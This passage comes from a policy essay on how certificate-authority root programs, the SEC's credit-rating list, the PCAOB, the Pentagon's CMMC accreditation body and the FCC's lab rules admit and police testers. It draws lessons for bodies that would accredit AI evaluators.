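Public logs did the most to expose certificate authorities' mistakes. Certificate Transparency, a system Google invented, records certificates and the time each one reached the log, and anyone can search the records. An employee of Comodo, a certificate authority, built the search tool that Mozilla used to investigate WoSign, one of Comodo's competitors. Authorities have a commercial reason to look for one another's mistakes, so browser makers get some investigative help without paying for it.

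Authorities also have to report their failures in public. D-Trust (2026), a German authority, reported itself for uploading an audit letter twelve days late. Firmaprofesional (2026), a Spanish one, published a report in July after Google's staff found certificates that broke Chrome's rules. Most of these faults are minor, but the reports let anyone see whether an authority keeps making the same mistake. Google based its case against Entrust on this kind of record.

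Open discussion makes it harder to settle a case privately. A certificate authority can still lobby a browser maker in private, but the browser maker then has to defend any odd decision to engineers who have read the same evidence.

Having several lists protects against leniency. Unlike an applicant to competing accreditation bodies, a certificate authority cannot settle for the most lenient list, because few websites would buy a certificate that fails in Chrome or on an iPhone. But the organisations that run the lists need to share what they know, as became clear when Mozilla learned of WoSign's faults only after sixteen months. Several of them now use a common database, and CCADB (2026) published the current rules for it in March.

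Auditors have escaped most of this scrutiny. Mozilla now opens public files on auditors who miss problems, and anyone can start one. But auditors do not have to respond, and Mozilla may close a file without a reply. Mozilla acknowledges that nobody publicly audits the auditors in a way that makes their performance easy to judge.

Ordinary audit reports also reveal little about what the auditor tested. To address this, Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced that authorities that issue website certificates must obtain a detailed report on their controls and how well these worked, for audit periods that begin on or after July 1, 2027. Mozilla describes the reports as a resource for itself, the auditors and the authority's managers, so the public may not see them.

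### The interests of browser makers

Browser makers can lose users by being strict. If Firefox rejects a certificate that Chrome accepts, users may blame Firefox and switch. This gives each browser maker a reason to wait for the others before rejecting an authority's certificates, especially when the authority is large.

Google has more complicated interests. It makes Chrome, which accounts for roughly two thirds of web browsing, and it also runs some of the public certificate logs and a certificate authority, Google Trust Services. It announced the authority in January 2017, two months before it proposed sanctions against Symantec. Mozilla's conditions for readmitting WoSign required every certificate to appear in at least one Google log and one independent log, and WoSign complained that it could hardly find an independent log large enough. Mozilla has long earned most of its income from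 a search agreement with Google, and it helped found Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these facts show only that Google has a motive to remove competitors. The evidence against Symantec was public, an outsider found the first part of it, and DigiCert gained Symantec's customers. Favoritism towards Google's own authority may be the greater danger, since a lenient decision attracts less attention than a removal. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla can still remove that authority from their lists, and its certificates appear in the same public logs as other authorities' certificates.

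A reader commenting on Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner and that innocent customers were suffering. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. That was a reasonable reply when Mozilla's browser had several strong rivals. It is less convincing for Chrome today, because a certificate authority that Chrome rejects loses most of its market and has no independent body to appeal to.

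### Article 45 and state-approved certificates

The EU has tried to limit browser makers' discretion by law. After the DigiNotar case, the European Commission proposed bringing website certificates into the regime for qualified certificates, under which national authorities supervise the issuers. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* objected that this would not fix the failures the case had exposed. Browser makers could ignore the resulting certificates until the EU revised eIDAS, its electronic identity regulation.

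The Commission's 2021 proposal for Article 45 required browsers to recognize qualified website certificates and display the owner's verified identity. Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against a later draft in November 2023. They feared that any member state could approve an authority under its influence, which could then issue certificates for intercepting citizens' traffic. They also feared that browsers could not remove such an authority without a government's consent. The draft would also have stopped browsers from imposing security requirements beyond those in EU standards.

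The Commission answered that the purpose was to tell people who was behind a website, and that browsers would remain free to decide how to encrypt connections and check the keys involved. It also complained, fairly, that the existing system let a few mostly American companies overrule the decisions of European regulators.

The final text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, keeps the duty to recognize qualified certificates and the ban on extra mandatory requirements for them. One of its recitals says the duty leaves browsers free to protect web traffic with the technology they consider most appropriate. A new Article 45a lets a browser take precautions against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. The browser must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's status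 intact, it must ask the browser to end the precautions.

This would probably have allowed Mozilla to block DigiNotar, since the break-in was real. It fits Entrust's case poorly, because Google acted on years of small failures rather than a security breach. If the recital means that a browser can recognize a qualified certificate as proof of identity and still demand a second certificate from an authority on its own list to secure the connection, that list remains intact. If courts or regulators reject that reading, a government could keep an untrustworthy authority in every browser by declining to withdraw its approval.

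DigiNotar's history partly supports the researchers, because the company had been officially registered since 2003 and stayed registered for about two weeks after browsers stopped trusting its website certificates. But the Dutch state eventually concluded from the same evidence that DigiNotar could not be trusted, and no European government has yet used Article 45 to make browsers accept a bad authority.

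### Proof of a bad certificate and proof of a weak evaluation

Browser makers caught WoSign and Symantec because a bad certificate is evidence against whoever issued it. Google knows whether it asked for a certificate in its name, and a log can show that the date on a certificate is false. Bad certificates also count against the issuer's auditor. Mozilla could reject EY's Hong Kong office as an auditor without seeing its working papers, because the public certificates contained errors that the office should have noticed.

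AI evaluations seldom leave evidence of this kind. An evaluator might report that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon, and a year later a researcher might find a way to make it do so. The evaluator may have been careless, or the researcher may have used a technique that did not exist at the time of the test. An admitting body would need the evaluator's records and access to the same version of the model to tell which, but the developer may have redacted the records and retired that version. A report that exaggerates a danger can be just as hard to disprove.

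Some misconduct by AI evaluators would be as easy to prove as WoSign's. A public log of evaluations could expose a backdated report, and a company register could expose a developer's hidden stake in an evaluator. Competing evaluators would have the same incentive as certificate authorities to look for such misconduct. But they could not find omitted questions by searching each other's tests, and a timid evaluator is most likely to fail by omitting questions.

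## Credit rating agencies and the board that oversees financial auditors

A credit rating is about as hard to disprove as an AI evaluation. It is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and a later default does not show that the opinion was careless. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, nevertheless built rules on credit ratings and so had to decide whose ratings counted. For thirty years its list of rating agencies was very hard to join, and the agencies on it faced little scrutiny afterwards. The SEC also supervises the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit public companies. The PCAOB, by contrast, registers most firms that apply and puts its effort into inspecting them.

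### A list without criteria

In 1975 the SEC changed its rule on how much capital securities brokers must hold against losses, letting them hold less against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO. According to Competition Policy International, the SEC wanted something more precise than the "recognized rating manuals" mentioned in older rules, and it immediately put Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch into the new category. Other regulations and private loan contracts later relied on the same category.

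The new term was hardly more precise. The SEC never defined it or explained how an agency could qualify, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the approach as "we know it when we see it". An agency had to ask the SEC's staff for a "no-action letter", a promise not to recommend enforcement against brokers who relied on its ratings. According to the SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007), the staff considered, among other things, whether the agency was nationally recognized by the main users of ratings.

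That test was nearly circular, because an agency with few customers could not show national recognition, and borrowers had little reason to pay for a rating that did not count under the rules. In 1998, after the SEC proposed writing the test into its rules, the Justice Department warned that the test would keep out almost every new firm.

Egan-Jones, a small Pennsylvania agency that sold its ratings to investors, first applied in 1998 and joined the SEC's list of recognized agencies only in December 2007. A Japanese agency, Rating and Investment Information (2002), pointed out to the SEC that more and more rules had come to rely on recognized ratings since 1975. Exclusion therefore harmed an agency more as time passed. SEC staff had no deadline for deciding on applications and published no criteria that a rejected applicant could dispute.

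| Date | Recognized agencies | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3 | The SEC accepted Moody's, S&P and Fitch |
| End of 2000 | 3 | The staff had added four agencies, and all four had disappeared in mergers |
| 2005 | 5 | The staff had added Dominion Bond Rating Service and A.M. Best |
| End of 2008 | 10 | Agencies could register under a new law |
| March 2024 | 10 | The original three earned 91 percent of the revenue |

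The Mercatus Center working paper *An Economic Analysis of the SEC's Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization (NRSRO)* concludes that the standard was an effective barrier to entry that protected the incumbents from competition. The numbers fit that conclusion, though the three agencies already dominated the market in 1975, so the list did not create their lead. The fact that they benefited also does not show that they asked for a vague test, which Carpenter and Moss would require as evidence of capture. An admitting body can protect incumbents unintentionally if it never tells anyone else how to qualify.

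Congress replaced the letters with a registration system in 2006. An applicant needed three years in business and statements from at least ten large investors who had used its ratings. The SEC had 90 days to register the applicant or begin proceedings to refuse it. Agencies that already held a letter did not need the investors' statements, which gave incumbents another advantage.

The number of agencies had doubled by the end of 2008, but easier entry also caused problems. In January 2013, Egan-Jones accepted a ban of at least 18 months on issuing recognized ratings of government debt and asset-backed securities, after the SEC found that it had exaggerated its experience in those areas when it applied to cover them. The SEC could punish this because the 2006 law let it examine registered agencies. Under the old system, it did not regularly inspect the agencies on its list.

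The reform also did little to reduce the three incumbents' dominance. Many investors' own guidelines still named them, and a borrower gains little from a rating by an agency that investors don't know. California's agency will face a similar problem with its first list of independent verification organizations (IVOs), since customers may get used to the first ones listed and keep hiring them after others qualify.

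### When the borrower pays

Investors used to pay for ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P began charging corporate bond issuers in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average. The difference disappeared once S&P charged issuers too.

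This "issuer-pays" arrangement lets a borrower shop for a good rating. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get a package of risky home loans the top rating from one agency would try another. The official commission on the crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities each working day. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the securities it had given that rating that year.

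Payment by issuers was probably only part of the reason. The agencies also relied on data from years when house prices kept rising, and many investors who earned no rating fees made the same mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* presents the link between issuer payment and overly favorable ratings as the view of the agencies' critics. But the earlier comparison of Moody's and S&P suggests that payment affects ratings even in quiet times.

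Adding agencies to the list may not curb inflated ratings, even though investors could then ignore the agencies that inflate them. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied Fitch's growth into a serious rival of Moody's and S&P between 1995 and 2006. Fitch's market share grew faster in some industries than in others. Where it rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the two larger agencies' ratings rose by between a tenth and a half of a step (A to A+ is one step) and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

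Fitch did not expand at random, so something else about those industries could explain part of the result. But the pattern returned after the crisis. In *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, Flynn and Ghent (2018) found that newer agencies rated mortgage-backed securities more generously than the incumbents did, and that the incumbents became more generous as the newcomers gained business. Admitting more testers can therefore make testing more lenient if the tested party still chooses among them, as developers do in Illinois.

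The SEC adopted one safeguard that California's act and the EU's AI Act both lack. Under its 2007 rules, a recognized agency may not rate a client that supplied 10 percent or more of its revenue in the previous year. To comply with such a limit, an AI evaluator funded by its clients would need at least eleven of them, and there are far fewer leading developers than that. The limit also does not protect against a preference that all clients share, such as every borrower's preference for a higher rating.

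### The auditors' regulator and its levy

Auditors have the same conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. Until 2002 the American profession largely supervised itself. Accounting firms reviewed one another's work, overseen by a Public Oversight Board that the profession funded. In May 2000 the board planned special reviews of whether firms were following the rules on auditor independence, and the profession's representatives refused to pay for them.

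After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit organization, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget and standards. Its powers over audit firms work in three stages:

1. **Registration.** A firm must register before it audits a public company. The PCAOB can refuse, but registration depends mostly on what the firm discloses.
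2. **Inspection.** Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least every three years. They choose individual audits, read the files and publish a report on each firm. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay secret if it corrects them within a year.
3. **Discipline.** The PCAOB can fine a firm, bar individuals from auditing or cancel a registration, and the SEC can review the penalty.

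The act also gave the PCAOB its own income from an annual levy that public companies must pay, based on their market value. Brokers have paid a share since 2011. The journalist Soyoung Ho reported in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (2025) that the levy for 2026 is $306 million, including $280.3 million from public companies. A company that dislikes an inspection of its auditor still has to pay. The PCAOB would also lose almost no income by removing a firm, unlike an accreditation body that depends on fees from a few evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would model a pooled fund for AI testing on this levy.

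The small number of large audit firms also makes it hard to remove one. Four firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, audit companies that account for about 80 percent of the American stock market's value. If the PCAOB canceled the registration of one of these "Big Four", the firm's clients would have to turn to the other three, some of which might already be selling them consulting services that an auditor may not provide to companies it audits. Large companies cannot change auditors nearly as fast as websites could replace Symantec's certificates.

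### The KPMG leak

In 2014 the PCAOB's inspectors found serious faults in about 54 percent of the KPMG audits they examined, the worst result among the Big Four. The following spring KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspection official, who brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. KPMG then hired another PCAOB inspector, Cynthia Holder. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG, passed Holder the confidential inspection lists for 2016 and 2017.

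The lists let KPMG repair its files before the inspectors saw them. An audit firm has 45 days after signing its report to complete its records, and in March 2016 KPMG partners used that time to re-review audits on the list. The scheme ended in February 2017, when a KPMG partner who had received a tip about an inspection reported it. KPMG told the authorities and in April dismissed six people, including the head of its American audit practice.

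Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. A jury convicted Wada and a senior KPMG partner, David Middendorf, in March 2019, and the others pleaded guilty. Middendorf was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, Wada to nine months and Holder to eight. In June 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle this case and another over cheating in its staff's training exams. In 2023 the courts threw out the convictions because an appeals court had interpreted the fraud laws more narrowly in a separate case about confidential government information.

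The lists may have improved KPMG's results. The share of its inspected audits with serious faults fell from 54 percent in 2014 to 38 percent in 2015, then rose to 43 percent in 2016 and 50 percent in 2017, after the leak came to light. Inspectors examined only about fifty KPMG audits a year, so chance could explain these changes. Even while KPMG had the lists, inspectors found serious faults in about two fifths of the audits they examined.

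This is the clearest case so far of careers undermining an admitting body. An official who wanted to work for an inspected firm gave it secret information, and the levy did not prevent this. The PCAOB never softened its policy towards KPMG and was itself deceived, so this was not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Still, inspections are much less useful to the public when the inspected firm knows where the inspectors will look. An AI admitting body that re-examined a random selection of finished evaluations would have to protect the list of selected evaluations just as carefully, particularly if its staff hoped to work for the evaluators.

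### Who can dismiss the board

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act originally let the SEC dismiss a PCAOB member only for good cause, such as abuse of authority. Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm that the PCAOB had inspected and criticized, helped challenge this protection in court. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the challengers. It assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause, and held that also protecting PCAOB members left the president with too little control over the board. The Court removed the good-cause condition and kept the rest of the system, so the SEC can now dismiss PCAOB members at will.

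SEC chairs from both parties have used this power or relied on it. In June 2021, under Gary Gensler, a Democrat, the SEC dismissed the PCAOB's chair, William Duhnke. Two Republican commissioners objected to the haste and warned that the decision could damage the PCAOB's independence. Erica Williams became chair in January 2022 and resigned in July 2025 at the request of Gensler's Republican successor, Paul Atkins, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

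In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and transferred its work to the SEC. The Senate removed the provision after its parliamentarian advised that it did not belong in a budget bill.

In January 2026 the SEC chose an almost entirely new PCAOB board (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY partner. Mark Calabria came from the White House budget office, and Steven Laughton had advised a previous board member. George Botic, the acting chair, kept a seat. The fifth member, Kyle Hauptman, took office in August at a ceremony at the SEC (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*). Laughton's initial term was due to end on October 24, 2026, according to The Accountant. Such a short term gives a member who wants to stay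 a reason to please the SEC from the first day.

The SEC also has considerable influence over the PCAOB's finances. In October 2025 the PCAOB proposed cutting its members' pay by 20 percent, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). Atkins had already said that the SEC would look at pay when it reviewed the budget. In December the PCAOB voted for much larger cuts, and the SEC approved them in January.

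| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million |
| Levy | $375.9 million | $306.0 million |
| Staff at year's end | 864 | 817 (expected) |
| Chair's pay | $672,676 | About $323,000 |
| Other members' pay | $546,891 | About $317,000 |

These figures overstate the immediate damage to the PCAOB's work. It spent about 6 percent less than its budget in 2025, and Botic said it could still do its job properly. However, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that in November the board approved a further cut, which still needs the SEC's consent.

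### Fewer faults, or fewer findings

PCAOB Chairman Logothetis wants inspectors to focus on each firm's quality controls and to use individual audits mainly to check whether those controls work in practice. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis argued that a small selection of audits cannot give a full picture of a firm. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis said in April the change could even lead to more inspections of individual audits.

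The argument is reasonable, but reviews of systems missed the fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse and the weak security at DigiNotar. *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a speech on the PCAOB's website, supports more attention to quality control but suggests that reviews of individual audits may have done the most to improve auditing. In September, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the PCAOB had also eased its new quality control standard, so it is less clear how demanding the new inspections will be.

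PCAOB inspectors found serious faults in 26 percent of the Big Four audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and only 8 percent in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37 percent to 5 percent in two years. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, asks in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) whether the firms improved that much or their regulator became more lenient.

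Kramer suspects that the PCAOB or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. Firms can contest a draft report with the PCAOB and then ask the SEC to review the final one. The four reports for 2024 all had the same date, but those for 2025 were dated up to nine weeks apart, and EY's was the last. The PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Nobody has said publicly whether they stayed out of decisions about EY's report.

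Kramer admits that this theory is speculative, and the way the PCAOB selects audits offers a serious alternative explanation. Kramer puts the odds that chance produced the Big Four's improvement between 2024 and 2025 at about 1 in 14,000, but the PCAOB does not choose audits at random. If inspectors picked easier audits in 2025, the rate could fall even if the firms did not improve and officials did not interfere. The firms may also have improved, as they had the year before. The PCAOB published a staff study of the earlier improvement but nothing similar for this much larger one, and the law keeps the draft reports secret. Audit committees, which oversee auditors on behalf of a company's shareholders, could ask the firms for the drafts, and Congress could probably demand them.

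### The case for control by the SEC

Because of the levy, the PCAOB does not need the goodwill of audit firms or their clients, but it does need the SEC's. Atkins sees this as proper democratic control. He called SEC oversight "a crucial check" on the PCAOB's considerable power over audit firms (quoted in Ho, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026) and compared the levy to a tax (King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026). Voters do not elect the PCAOB, so it is reasonable for officials nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate to decide how much it may collect.

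The budget also deserved scrutiny. Christina Ho, then a PCAOB member, said that it had grown by about 40 percent between 2022 and 2025 and that the PCAOB had regularly asked for more than it spent. Even after the cut, the chair earns more than most senior federal officials. Parker Poe notes that new administrations have often replaced PCAOB members. Logothetis thinks the PCAOB had already "been politicized" before 2026 (CFO Brew's *The PCAOB should not be a black box, chair says*).

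Those arguments justify the SEC's control of budgets, general priorities and appointments. They are a much weaker defense of changing inspectors' findings about a particular firm, if that happened. The SEC's power to review inspection reports gives firms some protection against unfair findings. But the same officials decide whether PCAOB members keep their jobs, so members may give way before any formal review begins. Reported White House direction of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) creates a similar danger.

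Few people inside the system are now in a position to object. In 2021 the two dissenting commissioners put their concerns on record, but by late January 2026 all three remaining SEC commissioners were Republicans. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. An AI admitting body with a levy would need to let outsiders see when its leaders overrule its inspectors. It could publish how many findings its leaders removed from each report, and why, without disclosing the confidential evidence behind those findings.

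## Two US cybersecurity schemes: defence contractors and the Cyber Trust Mark

The PCAOB can offend audit firms without losing its funding because companies have to pay its levy. The body that approves cybersecurity assessors for the Pentagon began in 2020 with no public money, and within months it was offering to promote companies it might have to oversee in return for up to $500,000 each. The dispute at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, has been about who owns the testers. The FCC has removed laboratories because of their ties to the Chinese government, usually without alleging that they tested anything badly.

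### A private body for the Pentagon

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether defense contractors protect sensitive military information. Under the original plan, outside assessors would review about 300,000 contractors, according to Perkins Coie's *DoD's Cybersecurity Verification Regime* (2020). The Pentagon had far too few staff to do these reviews itself, and someone had to decide who could be an assessor. In January 2020, the Pentagon helped set up a private nonprofit, the CMMC Accreditation Body, to make that decision. Now called the Cyber AB, it has an exclusive contract to approve the program's assessors, instructors and training providers.

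The Pentagon did not fund the new accreditation body. Unlike ANAB, which earns fees in many fields, the new body could earn them in only one, and at first it had hardly anyone to charge.

Its directors were volunteers, and several worked in the business they were about to oversee. Nextgov's *DOD's Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021) reported that multiple directors were also cybersecurity consultants, which critics thought gave them an unfair advantage in selling advice to contractors. Nicole Dean, a founding director who helped supervise the approval of assessors, was also head of information security at Accenture Federal Services, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Two Founding Board Members Set to Leave CMMC Accreditation Body*. Such overlaps are unsurprising in a new field, because volunteers need another income and the people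 who understood the scheme mostly worked for firms that would sell services or undergo assessment under it.

### Bronze to diamond

In 2020 the body announced a "Partner Program" with five tiers, from bronze at $5,000 to diamond at $500,000. Buyers would get publicity as a "recognized leader in cybersecurity", according to PubKGroup's *CMMC Board Offers Questionable “Partner Program,” But Quickly Backtracks*. Inside Defense reported that even the cheapest tier included a higher place in the body's online marketplace, where contractors would look for assessors, consultants and training materials.

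The tiers did not include approval as an assessor, but a contractor choosing from an official list could easily take a high place as a sign of quality. The body would also have found it hard to discipline a company that had just paid it $500,000, especially when the body had so little other income.

Critics called the program pay-to-play, and the body soon withdrew it. Evans of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, told Inside Defense that the program was "a little troubling" and that the body was right to withdraw it.

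Chairman Ty Schieber and communications director Mark Berman left the board that September. According to FedScoop, they had pushed for the program without the full board's approval, and several people described a tense vote over it. The Pentagon denied that anyone had forced them out. Federal News Network quoted a statement saying that Schieber felt it was time for new leadership. Defense One's *Shakeup at CMMC board* (2020) reported that the vice chair, Karlton Johnson, took over.

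Whatever the reason for the departures, the plan collapsed before it could affect many decisions about assessors, largely because the body had posted its prices on a public web page. If it had privately asked a few large firms for donations, outsiders might never have known.

### The rules arrive later

The Pentagon's main contract with the body, released by Washington Headquarters Services (2020), is dated November 25, 2020, two months after the departures. It gave the body until the end of March 2021 to submit a plan for meeting ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. Inside Cybersecurity reported that a plan for ethics and conflicts of interest was due at the same time.

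Binding federal rules took much longer. The final CMMC rule appeared on October 15, 2024, as NIST (2024) records. The text in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, gives the body several duties that would have been useful in 2020:

- It must comply with ISO/IEC 17011 and pass a peer evaluation. Until then it may authorize assessment organizations but not accredit them.
- Its directors and staff must undergo background investigations.
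- It must have policies on ethics and conflicts of interest, under which directors disclose their conflicts in writing to the Pentagon.
- It must hear appeals.

The Pentagon's program office can also review the body's decisions and examine alleged conflicts of interest (eCFR). This protects an applicant from a director who wants to keep out a competitor, but it also lets officials press for or against a particular assessor. If the office published its reasons whenever it reversed a decision, outsiders could more easily tell whether it had corrected a biased decision or acted on officials' own preferences.

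Under the rule, the body still depends on income from the people and organizations it approves, so it has a financial reason to approve more of them.

### A shortage of assessors, then a shortage of work

So far the body has not accredited too many assessment organizations. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, put their number at around 100 in May 2026. Experts told Host that the Pentagon needed thousands to shorten waiting times and reduce fees. Neither number is official, but there would still be a serious shortage even if they were far off.

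Existing assessors can charge more when the list of authorized assessors is short, but that alone does not show that they kept it short. Each organization must meet an international standard for inspection bodies within 27 months of authorization, which takes money and staff. Firms also had good reason to hesitate before investing in a program whose final rule took more than four years.

That hesitation proved justified in July 2026, when the Pentagon suspended the phase of the program that would have required outside assessments for many contractors from November 10, and began a 60-day review (Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*). Contractors must still protect the same information, but for now they assess themselves, and the government does some evaluations.

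SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's request for comments had drawn more than 1,100 responses, and that over half supported the pause. Many respondents complained about the cost to small businesses. In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) described several short- and medium-term changes from the Pentagon's task force.

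The contractors facing assessment got the relief they wanted, at least temporarily. The Pentagon gave a public reason that many small firms would recognize, so ordinary policymaking explains the pause at least as well as capture does. The Pentagon requested comments as part of the review that came with the pause, so the 1,100 responses cannot have caused it.

The assessors lost much of their expected work through no fault of their own. The same could happen to AI evaluators that spend heavily to qualify for a state or federal list if lawmakers then postpone the audits. The most cautious evaluators may wait until the work is certain, which would leave the first list to large firms that can afford the risk.

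### The Cyber Trust Mark

The Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for internet-connected consumer products. Under rules the FCC adopted in March 2024, a manufacturer that wants the label must have a laboratory test its product against cybersecurity standards. Private "label administrators" then review the manufacturer's application. A lead administrator helps develop the testing procedures and manages the laboratories.

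In December 2024 the FCC conditionally approved UL Solutions, a large American product-testing company, as an administrator and chose it as lead administrator (UL Solutions (2024)). The choice made sense because UL had long experience in certification, but it also meant that a company that sells testing would oversee other laboratories that sell it.

The inquiry that followed concerned the administrators' alleged ties to China, not that conflict. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had told the agency's Council on National Security to investigate UL and the other administrators. In June 2025 Fox News reported on an internal FCC document that said UL had "deep ties to China", including a joint venture with a Chinese inspection company, CCIC, and three "particularly alarming" testing locations. NTD's *FCC Reviews ‘Internet of Things’ Accrediting Program Over China Security Concerns* repeated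 these details, but NTD could not verify the document.

The joint venture was public knowledge, because the FCC recognized UL-CCIC as a test laboratory. The FCC had also approved UL under the 2024 rules, which barred administrators owned by, controlled by or affiliated with a "foreign adversary". Owning part of a business in China is different from having a Chinese part-owner, but it could still be a security problem, since Chinese officials could threaten the business to put pressure on its American parent. If the FCC saw this as a problem, it could have said so in a published decision and let UL reply.

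UL resigned on December 19, 2025, while the inquiry was still under way. In a letter quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, UL said it had delivered many of the "foundational elements" of the role and mentioned "other considerations" without explaining them. Nextgov's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) linked the resignation to the inquiry, but UL did not confirm this.

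The FCC then advertised for a replacement. It had approved 11 laboratories for the program, which was still not fully running, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator*. As with the removals at CAISI, the public has no official account to judge. A body that admits AI evaluators and wanted to remove an inconvenient one could get the same result by announcing an investigation and waiting.

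### The 10 percent rule

The FCC has handled ordinary test laboratories more formally. Radio devices such as phones need FCC approval, and private organizations do most of the approval work, as Stein and colleagues described. Laboratories measure the device, certification bodies review the results, and accreditation bodies vouch for the laboratories. The FCC recognizes all three types of organization.

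In May 2025 the FCC adopted new conditions for that recognition, set out in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025). No "prohibited entity" may directly or indirectly own 10 percent or more of a recognized organization, or otherwise control it. Prohibited entities include the governments of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and companies on several federal lists, such as the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

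Recognized organizations must certify their compliance and report every owner with a stake of 5 percent or more. The FCC publishes these reports, partly to help show whether a manufacturer owns a certification body that examines its products. A similar duty for AI evaluators would reveal whether a developer has a stake in one.

The FCC gave two main reasons for the rule. Laboratories see confidential designs before products go on sale, so a hostile government could collect those designs. A compromised laboratory could also ignore a fault or falsify a result and let dangerous equipment into American networks. The Justice Department supported both arguments.

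The Telecommunication Terminal Industry Forum Association, a Chinese group, replied that laboratories had caused no national security incidents and do not modify the products they test. It also called the list of adversaries discriminatory. In response, the FCC described the rule as a "proactive" measure against evolving risks but gave no example of sabotage by a laboratory.

American organizations had objections too:

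| Organization | Objection or proposal | FCC's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications Industry Association | Start with laboratories that a listed company wholly owns | A laboratory that was 99.99 percent owned would escape |
| TIC Council Americas, for testing companies | Require disclosure of owners instead of exclusion | Disclosure alone would not keep anyone out |
| A2LA, an accreditation body | Its assessors are technical experts and cannot investigate owners | Laboratories certify their own ownership |
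| A2LA | Let laboratories fix their ownership before removal | They get 30 days to explain or correct a problem |

The FCC's answers are reasonable, although 30 days is very little time to sell a large shareholding. A2LA also asked how a 10 percent stake creates a security risk. The FCC pointed to other federal rules that use the same threshold. This shows that the threshold is conventional, but not that it is right for laboratories.

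### The laboratories removed

The rules took effect in September 2025, a month after their official publication (FCC (2025)). On September 8, the FCC sent notices to seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled (FCC (2025)). The recognition of four other laboratories had expired since May. Two of those had asked for renewal, and the FCC refused both on September 8. By the end of the month, the notices covered 15 companies, according to Cooley's *FCC Acts in Campaign Against ‘Bad’ Equipment Test Labs* (2025).

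UL-CCIC received one of the first notices and had until October 14 to reply (FCC, 2025). Another went to a laboratory in Ningbo that carries the names of CCIC and TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified PIP's quality system. The FCC opened a formal case against the Ningbo laboratory on October 24 (*Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory*, 2025) and withdrew its recognition on February 12, 2026 (*Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory*, 2026). Urbach (2026) reported that three other Chinese laboratories lost their recognition at about the same time.

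CVC, a Chinese testing company, told the FCC that its laboratory operated independently and that no outsider controlled its tests. The FCC replied that CVC had conceded its affiliation with a state-owned holding company. The rule concerned ownership, so CVC could not satisfy it with evidence of good conduct, even a perfect testing record.

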